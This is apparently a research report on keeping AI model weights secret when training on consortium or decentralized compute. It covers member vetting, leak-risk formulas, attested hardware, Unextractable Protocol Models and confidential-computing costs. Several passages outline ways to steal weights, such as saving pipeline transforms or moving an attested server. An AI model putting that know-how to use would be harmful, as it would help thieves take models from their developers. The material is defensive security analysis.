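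Competing drug companies AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda have also jointly trained AISB-1-Fed, a model that predicts how proteins and potential drugs fit together. Apheris, which ran the project, reports in *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* that the model beat the strongest public model tested by 10 and 11 percentage points on two accuracy measures. The participating companies own the weights. Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold* quotes an earlier *Nature* report that there were no plans to make the consortium's model available to anyone else.

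AISB-1-Fed is therefore a closed model that separate organizations trained jointly, and the run was fairly large. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes almost a month of training on 80 H100s, 16 for each company. If every GPU sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the total would be about 8 × 10²² operations, slightly more than INTELLECT-1 used. The real figure is probably lower, because protein models tend to run less efficiently on these chips.

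The drug companies had an easier problem than the developer of a closed language model, because they own the result together and don't have to keep it from one another. They also started from OpenFold3, for which the OpenFold Consortium has published the weights, code and training data, so a thief would gain only the improvement from the private data. In an earlier project, *MELLODDY* (2022), ten drug companies trained together and each improved its own models.

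Eli Lilly's TuneLab comes closer to what a closed developer needs, because one company owns models that others help to improve. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* explains that Lilly lets other companies use some of its machine-learning tools, and in return they let Lilly train the models on their data.

There appears to be no public example of separate organizations jointly pretraining a large language model from scratch and keeping it closed. The joint projects that aim to build large general-purpose models plan to release them. NVIDIA (2026) announced a coalition with eight AI labs, including Mistral and Perplexity. The coalition will train its first model on NVIDIA's own cloud service and release it openly. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* plans an open base model that partners can adapt into models they own and control.

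Tapestry's first tests linked sites in India, Australia and the United States. With the same total training, halving the number of times the sites merged their weights made the result about a third worse. The project is designed so that no single authority controls a run, whereas the developer of a closed model would want to decide who stays in the run.

| Arrangement | Members | Who may see the weights | Released? |
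|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, across one company's sites | Google | Authorized Google staff | No |
| Claude, on rented clouds | Anthropic, with Amazon, Google and other providers | Authorized Anthropic staff; people dispute whether providers could extract them | No |
| Chandler | Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore | All three labs | No release announced |
| AISB-1-Fed | Five drug companies | The participating companies | No |
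| Project Tapestry | BharatGen, Monash University and other partners | Partners during training, then anyone | Planned |
| INTELLECT-1 and Consilience | Approved contributors | Every contributor during training, then anyone | Yes |

### Checking a member

A developer first has to establish which company it is dealing with and who owns it. Company records are more useful for this than an identity on Bittensor. But the company that signs the contract may not control the machines. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) describes cloud services in which one company makes the hardware, another operates the building, a third maintains the software, and others resell access. The developer would have to check every company that has access to the machines and forbid members from moving the work elsewhere.

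A competitor could also buy a consortium member halfway through a run and get whatever is already on that member's disks. A developer could refuse to work with competitors, though Anthropic's use of Google's chips suggests that not every closed developer is in a position to do so.

Members must obey the law where they operate, whatever they have promised the developer. A government might order a company to hand over the weights and forbid it from telling anyone. Spreading a data-parallel run across three countries increases this risk, because any of the three governments could demand the complete model.

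Staff checks should cover everyone who can reach the weights, including system administrators and technicians with access to the servers. A background check can reveal false credentials or undisclosed ties, but someone who passes may later accept a bribe, so it also helps to reduce the number of people with access. According to Carlson, the programs that exchange weights in the nuclear laboratories' project run on login nodes, which are computers shared with other users. Ordinary file permissions should keep those users out, but a developer with a valuable closed model would probably want dedicated machines.

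An inspector can examine a facility's locks, cameras and visitor records, check how it disposes of old disks, and compare its server logs with the agreed rules. But the consortium member controls the servers that produce the logs, and copying a large model can take less than half an hour, so a quarterly inspection would be unlikely to catch it.

The drug companies' project shows that large companies will accept admission checks. Apheris let a company into a training cycle only after it had finished its security approvals, tested the installation and reserved its GPUs. These checks protected the companies' data and kept the run on schedule. The companies also inspected and approved Apheris's software before installing it. A closed developer would ask for more intrusive checks, because it would be inspecting the members.

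### Whether damages can deter a theft

A contract can make a member pay if it copies the model. The threat works only if the member expects someone to discover the copying and prove it. If G is what the member would gain, q is the chance that the developer proves the theft, and D is the damages, then money alone deters a member when

q × D > G

Suppose five members share the work of a run like Covenant-72B, whose processors cost about $1.4 million, and each earns about $280,000. If copying the model saves a member the $1.4 million cost of training its own, and the chance of proving the theft is 10%, damages would have to exceed $14 million, or 50 times the member's fee, to deter theft. A small provider might refuse such a contract, or accept it and go bankrupt if it lost in court. If the contract capped damages at the fee, the expected penalty would be only $28,000.

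Proof that a member copied the model is hard to get because copying does not disturb the training. Even if the developer found its model for sale, it might not know whom to sue, since a copy taken at the end of a data-parallel round could have come from any site. A contract could make all the members pay, but honest companies would hesitate to accept liability for strangers.

Winning in court would not undo the theft either. A court can order a member to delete its copies, but it can't find copies that the member has hidden or sold abroad. The buyer never signed the contract, and the developer might have to sue in a country whose courts won't help.

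Reputation is a stronger deterrent for large companies. Rezabek and colleagues base their case for trusting data centers on the assumption that an operator would lose its reputation and future business after a physical attack. A cloud company with thousands of customers could lose far more than the fee from one training run. This deterrent also depends on somebody discovering the attack, and it is weaker for a failing company or an employee who plans to leave. Liability for damages does at least give a company a reason to monitor its staff.

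### How the risk grows with the number of members

If each of n members independently has a chance p of compromise during a run, the chance that at least one of them leaks the model is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each member's risk p is 1%, the total risk is 4.9% with five members and 51% with seventy. To keep the total at 5% with seventy members, the developer would have to cut each member's risk to about 0.07%. This fourteenfold reduction is probably harder to achieve than finding five good companies.

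Members also differ in how likely they are to be compromised, and the weakest one can account for most of the risk. Suppose four members each have a 0.1% chance of compromise and a fifth has a 5% chance. The chance that at least one is compromised is about 5.4%, and removing the fifth member lowers it to about 0.4%.

The formula assumes that members are compromised independently, which is rarely true. The five drug companies all used Amazon's cloud and the same Apheris software, so one flaw could have exposed all of them. If five members each had a 1% chance of compromise but were always compromised together, the chance of a leak would be only 1%. An attacker who needs one copy might instead try the members in turn and stop after the first success. If no two members were ever compromised in the same run, the chances would add up to 5% for five members and 70% for seventy.

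So if each of the five members really has a 1% risk, assuming independence gives nearly the highest possible overall risk. The 1% figure is hard to justify, because nobody has a record of past closed runs from which to estimate it. Shared software can also raise the risk for every member at once. If the common training program had a 3% chance of containing a flaw that attackers exploited everywhere, no member's risk could be below 3%. Attackers such as spy agencies would also look for the member with the worst security, and the risk would grow as the model became more valuable.

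Shared weaknesses do much more harm when an attacker needs something from every member, as with secure multiparty computation. If an attacker had an independent 1% chance of stealing each of five parties' shares, the chance of stealing all five sets would be one in 10 billion. If a single flaw exposed all five parties, the chance could be one in 100.

### Vetted members with attested hardware

A developer can combine vetting with confidential computing, though this makes training steps take perhaps 11% to 27% longer. The contract and the guards would discourage physical attacks like TEE.fail, and the hardware would keep out administrators and remote intruders.

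The developer then needs evidence that each machine really is in an approved building. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe how Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) provides it:

1. The hosting company records the unique identifiers of its processors as they arrive.
2. When the company installs a machine, the machine generates a new identity that lasts until a factory reset.
3. The company signs a token stating that this identity belongs to its inventory.
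4. When the machine later produces an attestation report, the hardware includes the same identity.
5. The developer compares the report with the token and sends the decryption key only if they match.

Unlike Rezabek and colleagues' 2025 design, POE does not check the hypervisor. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach think POE may be enough where one company owns and runs the machines, or where contracts bind the companies involved. But both designs depend on the hosting company being honest about its inventory. A dishonest operator could carry an approved server out of the building, attach equipment to its memory, and keep producing valid reports until the token expired, or for longer by renewing it.

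Outside inspectors could make this harder. iExec, a company in an industry alliance that verifies servers, describes visits in which members confirm that a machine is in a professional data center, with protections such as biometric locks and armed guards. They then tie its hardware identifier to that location. The visit establishes where the machine was on that day. To detect a later move, the developer would need seals, cameras or repeated visits. (SL5, RAND's highest level, would call for stricter control of both staff and buildings.)

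Combining guarded buildings with protected hardware helps most against outside hackers and individual employees. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone attempts a theft at each member, and the two protections together stop nine attempts in ten. The risk of a successful theft is then 0.1% per member, or about 0.5% across five members. The risk would fall much less if the likely thief were the member itself or a government that could give it orders, because management can let an attacker past the guards and sign whatever token the developer asks to see.

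A vetted consortium is hard to call untrusted compute. The developer still protects itself against the administrators, but it trusts the operators not to attack the hardware and excludes anyone whose building it can't inspect, including many of the cheapest suppliers. In security terms, the consortium is an ordinary multi-site cluster, much like the rented clouds that closed developers already depend on. It is still decentralized in the sense that the sites have different owners and may use low-communication training over the internet.

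A developer that can find five such providers should also check whether one of them could host the whole run. At a 1% risk per provider, using one instead of five would cut the chance of a leak from almost 5% to 1%. A consortium makes sense if no single provider has enough GPUs available, or if combining several would save enough money to justify the extra risk.

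## Split weights, delayed release and other partial arrangements

The best-known decentralized models have public weights, but a developer can also choose an arrangement between publishing a model and keeping all of it secret forever. It can split the weights among contributors, release the model after a delay, or send out only part of the work.

### What the builders of training networks want

Some companies want to train open models, which anyone may copy. When Prime Intellect started, it aimed to let anyone contribute compute, money or code to open models and share in their ownership (Fortune, 2024). It has since launched a platform where companies train their own models, so it evidently sees a market for private ones too.

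Pluralis Research, the company behind Node-0, wants models that contributors own jointly and nobody can extract. Its founder argues in *A Third Path* (Long, 2025) that volunteers will never supply enough computing for a leading model, so contributors have to be able to profit. They can't if anyone can take the weights and serve the model more cheaply. Long would therefore open up everything except the complete set of weights. A closed developer, by contrast, intends to have the complete weights itself.

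NEAR AI also argues that open models lack a sustainable business model, but it relies on trusted execution environments and rejects homomorphic encryption as too slow. Its plan for a jointly funded model is therefore vulnerable to attacks on these environments, such as TEE.fail.

### How Unextractable Protocol Models work

Splitting a model into pipeline stages does not keep it secret for long, because a contributor can copy one stage, leave, rejoin under another name and copy the next. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026; first appeared at NeurIPS 2025) proposes a way to stop stages copied at different times from working together.

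Suppose stage 1 ends by multiplying its activations by a weight matrix V, and stage 2 begins by multiplying the result by U. At regular intervals, the two stages share a random invertible matrix T and replace V with VT and U with T⁻¹U. The model's output stays the same, because

VT × T⁻¹U = VU

For example, suppose V and U are single numbers, 6 and 5, whose product is 30. A transform of 2 turns them into 12 and 2.5, and a second transform of 5 turns those into 60 and 0.5. Each pair still multiplies to 30, but an attacker who copied the 6 at the start and the 0.5 at the end gets 3. To recover 30, the attacker needs the product of the two transforms, which is 10, but honest machines delete each transform after using it. In a model with a billion weights, the product of the transforms is a matrix of about 4 million numbers.

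The method is meant to let a machine train without holding the weights or a usable part of them. A contributor can still read its piece of the weights, but that piece should not fit pieces copied at other times. Each machine sees the newest transform, so an attacker could match pieces copied one transform apart. New machines therefore have to wait for two transforms before they join.

The measured overhead is low. In training tests on three sizes of GPT-2, a transform every 100 steps added 1.6% to the running time and less than 1% to memory use, and the final loss stayed within 0.01 of ordinary training. Confidential computing, by comparison, added 11% to 27% to training time. When Long and colleagues ran a finished model, Llama 3.2 1B, with a transform every 30 seconds, responses took about 3% longer and GPU memory use rose by 10%. Rounding errors eventually ruined 16-bit models, but applying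 the transforms to a high-precision copy of the weights prevented this even after 10,000 transforms.

The method does not work with AdamW, because squaring the gradients removes the signs that a machine would need to convert AdamW's stored values after a transform. The training tests used Muon, an optimizer without this problem.

Long and colleagues also tried to repair a Llama 3.2 1B model stitched together from mismatched layers. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, started above 60,000, about the same as for random weights. Reducing it to 20 took at least 60% of the compute needed to train a model from scratch, and reducing it to 17 took about 80%.

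### Where the split could fail

The transforms do not protect the model from contributors who together hold all the stages at the same time. Long and colleagues assume an honest majority, but that alone does not prevent this. In a seven-stage run, seven colluding machines could assemble the model if each held a different stage.

Their analysis assumes that an attacker must collect every stage within three consecutive transforms. If the attacker runs a share p of the pool and each stage has R copies, the chance of getting a particular stage in that time is

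q = 1 − (1 − p)³ᴿ

With S stages and K transforms over the whole run, the chance of getting the complete model at least once is about

1 − (1 − qˢ)ᴷ⁻²

where the exponent on q is the number of stages. Take an attacker with 1% of a large pool, seven stages and 600 transforms. With five copies of each stage, the chance is about 0.06%. With 16 copies, it is 51%. A larger pool is therefore less safe if the extra machines serve as more copies of the same stages. The formula assigns machines to stages at random each time, and the chance would be lower if each machine had to keep its stage, as Long and colleagues recommend.

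The three-transform limit looks doubtful. A machine that stays in one stage receives every new transform at both of that stage's boundaries, and a dishonest machine can save them. An attacker who holds stages 1 and 2, gives up stage 1, and later gets stage 3 could use the transforms saved from stage 2 to convert all three pieces into a matching set. By continuing along the pipeline, the attacker could apparently collect the whole model with two machines. Weights change during training, so this would work best near the end of a run or on a finished model. The paper's security analysis does not cover such an attacker.

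The retraining figures may also overstate how hard the attack is. The tests used ordinary fine-tuning on the stitched model. An attacker could instead freeze the copied weights and train only the missing conversions between stages, which have far fewer parameters. The paper reports no test of this.

In another attack, the attacker sends identical activations across a boundary at two different times and calculates the missing transform from the difference. Long and colleagues would catch this by checking whether a machine's activations look normal. *SENTINEL* (2026) reports that checks on activations and gradients fairly reliably detected attempts to disrupt split training in models of up to 4 billion weights. But Pluralis Research's *Overview* of its training system lists defenses against malicious contributors as future work.

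Everything except the weights can stay public in this design, including the code, architecture, hyperparameters and training text. A rival with enough money could then repeat the run. For a model like Covenant-72B, whose processors cost about $1.4 million, the split would keep out people who want a free copy but would not stop a large company. A developer who wants to keep its training recipe secret would need other protection.

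Long claims that hiding the weights from everyone allows much better auditing than releasing the final weights. But the later paper concedes that nobody could inspect or disable the hidden weights, which would rule out some safety evaluations and help people run harmful services.

### A split run whose operator can assemble the model

A closed developer would want to keep a complete copy of the model while preventing contributors from getting one. Pluralis has come close to this in practice, though without using the transforms. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a model of 8.6 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. The run used 330 contributor machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, and processed about 63% as many tokens per unit of computing capacity as a centralized H100 cluster.

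Pluralis had its own machines in all seven stages and regularly saved checkpoints from them, so it could have put the full model together, although Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever possesses the full weights. Contributors could join only the five middle stages, which held 20 of the 32 transformer blocks, so they could not have copied the first and last stages from their own machines, however many of them colluded.

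This is a simple way to protect a closed model, but the developer has to supply some of the compute itself. Pluralis supplied all the capacity for the first and last stages, which made up 30% of the pooled total, plus four machines in each middle stage. Nobody has measured how much training a thief would need to replace the missing stages, so it is hard to tell how much protection this gives.

Contributors could also come and go easily during the run. Pluralis admitted 208 clients, and 106 of them later rejoined. A system that relies on attackers not moving between stages would need much stricter admission.

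### Keeping a model secret until its release

With a delayed release, the developer has to keep the weights secret only from the point in training when a copy becomes valuable until the release date. If a run takes three months and the developer then sells exclusive access for six, a contributor that copies the finished model could use it for six months before the weights become public.

A leak at 80% of training would be nearly as bad as one at the end. For a run like Covenant-72B, the thief would get about $1.1 million worth of computing and could finish training for about $280,000, whereas a thief who took the model at 10% would still have to pay for the other 90%. The model would also already be good at 80%. The Chinchilla formula, a standard way to predict loss from model size and amount of text, gives a loss of about 1.96 for 72 billion weights after 80% of the tokens and 1.95 after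 all of them. The formula describes completed runs, so a copy taken midway would be somewhat worse until the thief lowered the learning rate and trained a little longer. Moving the last fifth of pretraining to the developer's own machines would therefore protect very little.

The harm from a leak depends on why the developer is delaying release. If the developer only wants some months of exclusive sales, it can lose at most the revenue from the remaining months, and it can publish the model itself as soon as a copy appears. Contracts with vetted members also work better in this case, because a member gains less from a copy that will soon be free. If the developer is waiting to test the model for dangerous abilities, a leak defeats the purpose, because nobody can withdraw the copy if the tests go badly. That model needs the same protection as a permanently closed one until the tests are over.

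### Sending out part of the work

A developer can give the pool only work that does not require its secret weights. Whether this is possible depends on the job:

| Work for the pool | Model on contributors' machines | What stays with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a public base model | The base model | The private fine-tuned version and its data |
| Generating synthetic training text | An existing open model | The closed weights and the choice of which text to use |
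| Running tests that score a model's answers | None | The weights, though contributors see the answers and the tests |
| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | The closed model, usually 2 to 5 steps out of date | The optimizer state and the newest weights |

Public pretraining followed by private fine-tuning is the most practical of these. The ban on copying does not apply to the base model, and contributors never hold the fine-tuned one. The developer doesn't need its own pool if a suitable open model already exists. According to a statement about Prime Intellect published by Intel Capital, companies are already adapting open models to their own products in this way. A developer without trusted machines could use secure multiparty computation to train a small private adapter. However, competitors can start from the same base, so the developer's whole advantage has to come from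 the later training.

Using contributors' machines to generate synthetic data doesn't expose the closed model's weights, because those machines don't train or run that model. Prime Intellect generated synthetic data on a decentralized network in its SYNTHETIC-2 project, splitting the generating model into pipeline stages. Contributors see the text they produce, but they need not learn which parts the developer keeps. The developer would have to check the text, since a contributor could return poor or deliberately harmful examples.

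A developer that sends reinforcement learning to outside machines would have to protect the ones that generate attempts as carefully as any others that hold the weights. These machines need a copy of the weights, and a copy that is five steps old is almost as valuable as the current one, so all four premises of the argument against closed training still apply. Sending this work out is attractive because it can use most of the computing power. In INTELLECT-2, according to Epoch AI, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much as those that updated the weights.

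### Small models trained on sensitive data

A hospital's model may be worth little to a competing AI company but still reveal something about patients. Someone with the weights may be able to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data, an attack known as membership inference. *SENTINEL* lists this attack among the threats to decentralized training that its checks don't address. The likely attackers, criminals looking for records to sell or curious employees, are generally less capable than a state that wants a frontier model.

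Often the hospital doesn't need a pool and can use one well-protected server, which is simpler and safer. Training a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A server with eight B200s could do that in about seven hours, for roughly $350 at $50 an hour. Fine-tuning an existing model on a few million words of notes would take much less.

Hospitals have a better reason to train together when each has too few records of its own, for example on a rare disease. The pool is then a few known institutions with legal duties to protect patients, so an owner is much less likely to copy the weights than in an open pool. If all the hospitals may use the finished model, copying it among themselves is not a breach. The updates they exchange are a bigger worry, because fine-tuning on medical notes may use batches small enough for an attacker to reconstruct the notes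 from the updates.

Confidential computing suits this case well because each hospital could keep its server in a locked room, and a physical attack would then require a dishonest insider. Unextractable Protocol Models would help much less, since they protect the weights but not the training data. Criminals who want patient records may find it easier to break into a hospital's ordinary record system than to attack the model.

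## Whether distributed compute stays cheap once confidentiality is paid for

A developer might accept the slowdown from confidential computing if contributors' machines cost much less than a data center. At late-2026 prices, a pool restricted to hardware with a confidential mode would probably cost about as much as a data center, or more. The largest discounts come from gaming cards, which have no confidential mode, and from token payments that shift the cost to investors.

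### A break-even formula

Suppose a pool charges a fraction r of the central price for a GPU-hour of equal power. It trains at relative efficiency e, because the sites spend time communicating and learn less from each step, and confidential mode takes away a fraction t of its throughput. The cost of the same training, relative to a data center, is

r / (e(1 − t))

With r = 0.5, e = 0.8 and t = 0.2, the cost ratio is 0.78, so the pool is 22% cheaper than a data center. If r rises to 0.8, the ratio is 1.25 and the pool costs 25% more. The two cost the same when r = e(1 − t), which is 0.64 here, so contributors would have to charge 36% less than a data center for the pool to break even.

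If the developer would use confidential mode in a rented data center anyway, t applies to both costs and cancels out. The relative cost is then r/e, and the pool only has to be 20% cheaper.

For training all of a model's weights, the measured values of t run from about 0.10 to 0.21. The value of e is less certain. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the run's GPUs reached 43% of their theoretical speed without communication between sites, 41.4% with sites across the United States and 36.2% with sites worldwide. So e was about 0.96 across the United States and 0.84 worldwide. Covenant-72B's sites were computing 94.5% of the time.

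These figures measure how busy the hardware was and leave out the learning lost by distributing the training. Counting the one-third loss that Epoch AI estimates for eight sites would lower INTELLECT-1's worldwide figure to 0.56. A developer might also pay for work it doesn't use. Lidin and colleagues counted an average of 24.4 active contributors per step in Covenant-72B, but the training used updates from only 16.9. If the developer had paid all active contributors equally, e would have been about 0.65.

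Slow connections can lower e further. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about three times as much over 100-megabit links as in one place, which corresponds to an e of about 0.33 if hardware prices are equal. This estimate comes from a model, and there is little data to check it against. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that decentralized projects typically do not report their total costs.

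The table gives the relative cost for a range of values, with t fixed at 0.2.

| Price ratio r | e = 0.95 | e = 0.8 | e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 1.0 | 1.32 | 1.56 | 2.08 |

The cost depends much more on r and e than on t. With r = 0.6 and e = 0.8, raising t from 0.10 to 0.21 increases the relative cost only from 0.83 to 0.95.

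No plausible discount offsets the cost of homomorphic encryption or secure multiparty computation. With homomorphic encryption, a B200 would have to rent for less than three thousandths of a cent an hour to break even. Even if every GPU were free, secure multiparty computation would still require an estimated $70 billion in data transfer.

### Where the discount comes from

Idle machines are the most appealing source of cheap compute. Someone who has already paid for a GPU can profit from any price above the cost of electricity and wear. Targon, Manifold Labs' computing marketplace, offers a home server with H100s for $205,850 and estimates its running costs at $7,020 a year. If the server lasts four years, the purchase comes to about $51,500 a year, so an owner who ignored the purchase price could cover the running costs by charging about 12% of the full cost.

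But the owner can usually rent the machine to someone else. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October. Few owners would accept much less for long. The machines that stay idle are probably hard to rent because they are old, poorly connected or free only at odd hours.

Ordinary clouds also sell their idle time cheaply. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found that interruptible rentals of recent GPUs cost about 46% less than normal ones. The price of a pool whose members come and go should be compared with this discounted price, which removes much of the pool's apparent advantage.

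Cheap local electricity matters less because it affects only running costs. Even free electricity would cut the four-year cost of Targon's H100 server by at most 12% and of its H200 server by at most 9%.

Consumer GPUs offer a larger and more lasting saving. *Puro-2B* (2026), which describes a small model trained on gaming cards, calculates that an RTX 5090 provides about 2.7 times as much 16-bit compute per dollar of purchase price as an H200. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) compares a server with eight RTX 4090s, at $2.32 an hour, to one with eight A800 data-center GPUs, at $8.16. With software designed for the gaming cards, the RTX 4090 server cost less per token for every model tested.

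Token subsidies lower the price customers pay for compute, but not the cost of providing it. Bittensor's newly created tokens were worth about $1 billion a year when Manifold published *No Such Thing As Free Gas* (2025). At the time, GPU owners on Targon earned about $2.80 an hour for an H200, and Manifold wrote that speculation funded all of it. Two months later, in its *Series A Announcement* (2025), the company compared these payments to Uber's early subsidies for drivers.

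Lium's *Idle pay and rented extra* describes a similar arrangement in another part of Bittensor, where owners can earn tokens even while nobody is renting their machines. According to Sarı, Lium's median H100 price in November 2026 was $1.79 an hour, compared with $3.92 across all the providers tracked, a ratio of r = 0.46. This is a real discount for developers, but it lasts only as long as people keep buying the token. Investors may also be less willing to subsidize a closed model unless they get a share of its revenue.

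Many of the contributors Manifold described were renting their hardware from clouds such as Nebius. In those cases the pool added no compute to the market, and token holders paid the difference between what the cloud charged and what customers paid. Manifold argues that cheaper loans could produce a lasting saving, since lenders would take less risk if hardware owners could rent to a whole network instead of depending on one company's success. That is plausible, but Manifold presents it as a forecast.

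### What confidential GPUs cost

Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* shows how much less a developer pays to rent the same chips with less controlled hosting. Runpod's Secure Cloud runs in data centers, while independent hosts supply the machines for its Community Cloud. Phala's *GPU TEE Marketplace* lists prices for GPUs with NVIDIA's confidential computing and Intel's TDX. The table gives dollars per GPU-hour in November 2026. The Community Cloud figures for the H100 and H200 are starting prices.

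| GPU | Runpod Community Cloud | Runpod Secure Cloud | Median across providers (Sarı) | Phala, confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.69 | 4.39 | 3.92 | 3.08 |
| H200 | 3.59 | 5.29 | 4.61 | 5.50 |
| B200 | Not listed | 7.99 | 7.99 | Not listed |
| B300 | Not listed | 8.99 | 9.32 | 8.50, for at least a month |
| RTX 5090 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.72 | No confidential mode |
| RTX 4090 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.48 | No confidential mode |

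The pool's relative cost depends heavily on the choice of central price. The Community Cloud H100 costs 61% of Runpod's own Secure Cloud price, 69% of the median advertised price, and 98% of the $2.74 that EconoTimes reports for actual rentals in October. With e = 0.84 and t = 0.2, the pool's relative cost would be 0.91, 1.02 and 1.46 respectively. Runpod doesn't advertise a confidential mode at the Community Cloud price.

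Phala's prices are a more direct test. Relative to the median price for the same chip, they give an r of 0.79 for the H100, 0.91 for the B300 and 1.19 for the H200. With the same e and t, the relative costs are 1.17, 1.36 and 1.78, so all three cost more than ordinary central compute. Phala rents its H100s only one or two at a time, which is too few for a site in a run like Covenant-72B. A developer planning a long run would also reserve its GPUs in advance. The median price of a reserved B300 is $5.02, though commitments vary in length, while Phala charges $8.20.

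Phala listed a confidential H200 at $3.50 an hour in May 2026, and its price had risen 57% by November. Prices for ordinary GPUs rose too. Runpod charged $2.99 an hour for an H100 in July, according to Vast.ai's *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?* (2026), and $4.39 in November. A confidential server can also do ordinary work, so its owner has little reason to rent it out for less than the market price.

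Some cloud providers charge extra for confidential mode. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists a surcharge of $0.98 an hour for each H100, plus smaller fees for processor cores and memory. The GPU surcharge alone is a quarter of the median H100 price.

Targon is the best evidence that confidential compute could still be cheap. It estimates that owners of its H100 home server, which supports confidential computing, will earn $2.00 an hour, presumably per GPU. That estimate gives r = 0.51 and a relative cost of 0.76. But Targon's network has relied on subsidies, and the server would sit in its owner's home, where an attack like TEE.fail is easiest.

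A developer can also rent cheaper GPUs without relying on unknown contributors. Runpod charges $9.59 for a B200 in a multi-server cluster and $7.99 for one rented separately. Low-communication training can use separate eight-GPU servers, so r would be 0.83 even with a single supplier. With e = 0.95 and t = 0.12, the relative cost is 0.99, so the developer would roughly break even.

### What excluding gaming cards costs

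Losing access to gaming cards can raise costs more than the slowdown does. If an RTX 4090 sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second in training and an H200 sustains four times as many, four RTX 4090s match the throughput of one H200. At the median prices, the four RTX 4090s cost $1.92 an hour and the H200 costs $4.61, so r is 0.42 for the gaming cards. Replacing them with H200s makes each unit of computing 2.4 times as expensive, whereas a 20% throughput loss makes it 1.25 times as expensive.

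Pluralis-8B was trained mostly on consumer GPUs at about 63% of a centralized cluster's efficiency, which suggests that training on a real distributed pool can still cost less. With r = 0.42, e = 0.63 and no confidential mode, the relative cost is 0.66. The developer would save about a third, but contributors could read the weights on their machines.

Excluding gaming cards would not have affected Covenant-72B or INTELLECT-1, because both already ran on data-center GPUs. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory and no NVLink, so it is poorly suited to a method in which every site trains an entire large model. The exclusion matters for small models, for large models split across many machines, and for reinforcement learning.

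Excluding consumer GPUs would probably raise costs most for reinforcement learning. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) explains that consumer GPUs could generate the model's attempts at problems, which took about four-fifths of that run's computing. If those GPUs cost 42% as much per unit of computing as data-center GPUs, the whole job costs 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 = 0.54 of the data-center price, so excluding them would nearly double the cost. The savings are similar when generating text depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, as it often does, because an RTX 4090 also costs about half as much as an H200 per unit of memory bandwidth.

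The server edition of the RTX PRO 6000 is the cheapest NVIDIA card with a confidential mode, but it only partly closes the price gap with consumer cards. Runpod rents an RTX PRO 6000 for $2.69 an hour, nearly twice its Secure Cloud price for an RTX 5090. The two cards have the same memory bandwidth, but the RTX PRO 6000 has three times as much memory.

### Costs outside the formula

*DICOMPUTE* (2026) proposes a fuller measure of what AI inference costs. It adds up the costs of hardware, energy, networking, operations, security and audits, failures, and payments to providers, then divides the total by the number of requests completed. The same approach works for training if the developer divides by useful training steps.

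Attestation takes little computing, but the developer needs staff to run the key broker, review every new software version and respond when researchers break a chip's security. Vetting and audits cost roughly the same for each member however much computing it supplies, so small contributors cost more per unit of computing. Insurance could cover some of the loss from a theft, but insurers would have little evidence for pricing it.

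The expected loss from theft can be larger than the whole saving. The pool is worthwhile only if

C(1 − k) > F + pL

where C is the cost of central training, k is the pool's relative cost, F is the cost of vetting, audits and similar work, p is the added chance of a leak, and L is what a leak would cost the developer.

A run of Covenant-72B's size takes about 222,000 B200-hours. At the November median price, this costs about $1.8 million, up from the $1.4 million implied by Cruz's earlier figure of $50 an hour per site. With k = 0.78, the pool saves about $390,000. Suppose a leak would cost the developer $10 million and each provider has a 1% chance of leaking the model. Using five providers instead of one raises the chance of a leak from 1% to 4.9%, which adds an expected loss of $390,000. This cancels out the saving, even before counting the cost of audits.

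The $10 million and the 1% are only illustrations. If a leak cost the developer only the $1.8 million it spent on computing, the added expected loss would fall from $390,000 to about $70,000. Guarded buildings and attested hardware that stopped nine in ten thefts would cut the $390,000 to about $40,000, but guarded buildings also raise r toward the data-center price.

### Reasons to pay more

A developer that can't get enough GPUs in one place may have reason to train on distributed machines even if they aren't cheaper, because its alternatives are to wait or to train a smaller model. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand GPUs of every type were sold out in early 2026, and that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Supply was still tight in the fall. Nebius raised its GPU prices by 17% to 21% on October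 1, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

A pool that costs 25% more than a data center would add about $440,000 to a run of Covenant-72B's size. A company might pay that to avoid waiting several months. However, the hardware such a pool needs is also the hardest to find. In early November, Sarı could confirm availability for only 15% of B200 listings and 10% of B300 listings, compared with 57% for the RTX 4090. These figures are rough because many of the other listings gave no stock information, but a confidential pool would probably be competing with everyone else for the same scarce chips.

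Access to power is a stronger reason for very large developers to distribute training. Epoch AI describes how a company that can't secure 10 gigawatts in one location could split a run among ten one-gigawatt sites. Small developers rarely need that much power, and a company large enough to need it can build or lease the sites itself, so it can distribute the run without admitting unknown contributors.

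A developer might also accept a higher cost to avoid depending on large clouds, especially if it competes with its own cloud provider or worries that one company could cut it off. A pool offers that independence only if its members own their machines. If they rent from Nebius, or if the developer accepts only servers that a large cloud company vouches for, the developer still depends on those companies and also has to manage the pool.

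## Whether any route meets the higher weight-security levels

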